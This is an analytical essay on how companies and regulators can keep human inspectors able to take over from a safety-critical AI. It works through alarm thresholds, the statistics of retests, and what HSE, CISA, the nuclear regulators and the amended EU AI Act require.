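A company that has cut its staff may no longer be able to stop the AI safely. In approval mode, the AI finds 80% of defects, provided inspectors confirm its correct flags. Four practised inspectors working without it find 34%, so switching it off would increase the number of defects found only if the AI's sensitivity fell below 34%. A company with ten practised inspectors could switch it off at any time without finding fewer defects.

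The company should therefore set its limits while it still has enough people to act on them, and one of those limits should be a minimum number of inspectors. If it already has too few, it can leave a faulty AI running and have the four inspectors read as many unflagged images as they can while it recruits more.

CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, such as minimum levels of performance and safety for the AI's output, but they suggest no figures. Their worked example, an AI that predicts failures of an industrial generator, has three measures of success: 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. All three could be met while the maintenance crew lost the skill to assess a generator without the AI.

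### Setting limits with little data

The pipeline company can afford to give its team of ten about 12 seeded defects a quarter, roughly the number in the cheaper practice plan. It is hard to choose a limit that catches a real decline without constant false alarms. The table gives each rule's chance of raising an alarm, assuming the readings are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Team in practice (finds 85%) | Team out of practice (finds 60%) |
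|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer found out of 12 | 9% | 77% |
| 7 or fewer found out of 12 | 2% | 56% |
| 36 or fewer found out of 50 | 1% | 97% |
| 8 or fewer out of 12, then 36 or fewer out of 50 in a retest | 0.1% | 75% |

With the first rule alone, a competent team would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm each year. CISA and its partners advise operators to compare an AI's false positives with the base rate of true positives, and the same comparison is useful for these alarms. If the team is out of practice in one of every 20 quarters, about seven in ten alarms under the first rule will be false.

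A retest solves most of this problem. After the first alarm, the team takes a larger test, and the company steps back to advisory mode only if the team fails that too. If a tenth of the images in the retest show a defect, the retest takes 500 readings, which is half a year's work for one inspector. A good team would need a retest about every three years. Stepping back to advisory mode for a quarter means reading 2,500 images instead of 100. After a few needless steps back, managers would also learn to ignore the limit or argue for a looser one.

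The same shortage of data affects limits on the AI's own performance. The yearly audit of 10% of the unflagged images would find about four defects if the AI misses 40 a year, and about eight if it misses 80. An alarm set at eight or more defects would go off falsely in about 4% of years, but would fail to catch a doubling of misses about 45% of the time. The company should combine this limit with the fixed set of known images, which it can easily rerun after every software change.

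The company can enforce some limits without statistics, because it knows how many inspectors it has, whether a drill is overdue, whether someone tested the latest software version, and whether the AI closed a case without outside evidence. A single breach of these limits is enough to act on. For example, if a drill is overdue, the company could bar further staff cuts until the drill has taken place.

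### What the rules require

HSE states that health and safety law in Great Britain requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, with controls that reduce the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Most of this law comes from a 1974 Act that sets goals rather than methods, so it applies to any technology. An employer who names the refuse lorry's crew as the safeguard for a failed camera would find it hard to call the assessment adequate without knowing whether the crew can still do the job without the camera. But HSE's description of the duty does not mention unaided skill, and an employer could assess the risk without measuring that skill.

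The guidance from CISA and its partners comes closer to what the analysis needs. Besides thresholds, it recommends that operators log the AI's inputs and outputs, know when its results are unreliable, and include in their safety and incident plans ways to bypass or replace it. It also says that human involvement keeps people trained for an emergency. However, the guidance is voluntary, and the performance indicators it recommends measure the AI's effectiveness.

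The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2024) wrote a joint paper on AI with its Canadian and US counterparts. The paper grew out of an informal partnership that began in March 2022, according to CNSC's *Trilateral Principles Paper on the Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Activities*. NucNet reports that the regulators believe success will depend on "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI. The paper expressly sets no requirements and gives no guidance, so a nuclear operator that doesn't test anyone isn't in breach of it.

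The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The delay covers deployers, the companies that use the systems, as well as the providers that supply them (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

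When the duties apply, providers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and keep its logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think using the system as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend it without undue delay. The pipeline company could then be legally required to stop using an AI even though its four remaining inspectors can't take over the work.

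Providers must also monitor their systems after sale under a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for such plans, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A plan that relied on the AI's logs would have the same gap as the pipeline company's records.

Deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the amended text adds that they need not guarantee any particular level. A training certificate may well be enough to meet this duty, which is a reason not to accept the certificate as evidence for anything else.

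Companies also have to work out whether their system counts as high-risk. Under the amended definition, a tool used solely for convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor might describe the pipeline AI as a way to save inspectors' time, but a missed defect can cause a leak, so the AI is probably a safety component. It is less clear whether the refuse lorry's camera is high-risk because, according to White & Case, the Omnibus took machinery off the list of products subject to the full high-risk rules and left it to further legislation.

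| Source | Legal force | Requires a measurement of unaided skill? | Requires an independent check of reported success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-assessment duty described by HSE | Binding now | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Voluntary | No | No, though it recommends checks against other sensors |
| Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators' paper | None | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not expressly, though "competence" may imply it | Not expressly; deployers monitor according to the provider's instructions |

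The US rules on pilots' simulator practice, pipeline communication tests and track measurements are more specific, but none requires regular tests of how well people perform after years of working with AI.

### Whether to make measurement mandatory

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act already implies some measurement, because its requirement that oversight be effective is meaningless if nobody assesses whether measures against automation bias work. Without such assessment, they expect many providers to be tempted to treat their duty as just notifying users that the bias exists. They also think deployers should share the duty, because workload and working conditions contribute to the bias and providers can't control either.

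There is also an economic argument for requiring companies to run the tests. The company pays for them, while the people living near the pipe bear much of the harm if it doesn't run them. A manager who tests voluntarily may also report worse figures than a competitor who has never tested.

However, Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that automation bias is difficult to prove. A single decision rarely shows it, and repeating a workplace's decisions as an experiment would probably cost too much. In areas such as hiring, people may not even agree on which decision was correct. This last problem is much smaller for a pipeline, because a crew can dig to check. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that measures against the bias could make people reject too many correct outputs and lose the benefits of the AI.

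EU lawmakers took cost into account when they amended the Act. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites a heavier compliance burden than expected, partly because technical standards were late, and an additional burden from the old literacy duty, particularly for smaller companies. A small company also gets less precise results for its money.

Measuring inspectors' skill takes much less work in shadow mode than after the move to approval mode. In shadow mode, inspectors already read every image, so adding 20 known defects for each of the ten inspectors means 200 extra readings, or 2% more work. After the move, a separate test of 200 images per inspector takes 2,000 readings, as many as two inspectors used to do in a year. A rule that required companies to measure a baseline before deployment would therefore create far less work than one that required them to reconstruct it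 later.

Delay could also lead to deaths if it kept a better system out of use. If the pipeline company waited six months to start advisory mode, it would find about five fewer defects. If a new AI found 95% of defects, waiting six months to use it would mean finding about ten fewer. In the earlier example, an out-of-practice team of ten found 13 fewer defects in a single three-month outage than a practised one. So a short delay is worth accepting if such an outage is likely, but an open-ended wait for perfect measurements is not. A company doesn't need to delay at all if it collects its baseline during a shadow trial it would have run anyway.

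Regulators could not replace these measurements by approving the AI before use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), which received funding from Microsoft, notes that rules for AI that controls physical processes tend to rely on testing and certification beforehand, and argues that supervision after the event becomes ineffective when AI acts autonomously. This is a good reason to test the AI early. But inspectors begin to lose skill only after deployment, so a certificate issued on the first day can't show whether they could take over in the third year.

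Requiring companies to test their staff wherever they use AI would be hard to justify, because losing many skills does no harm. The case is much stronger when a company tells its regulator that people will catch the AI's errors or take over from it in safety-critical work. The company is then relying on those people as a safeguard and should have to test them, as it would test a relief valve. Small companies could lower the cost by pooling their tests. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards, which are still being prepared, to refer to current research on automation bias.
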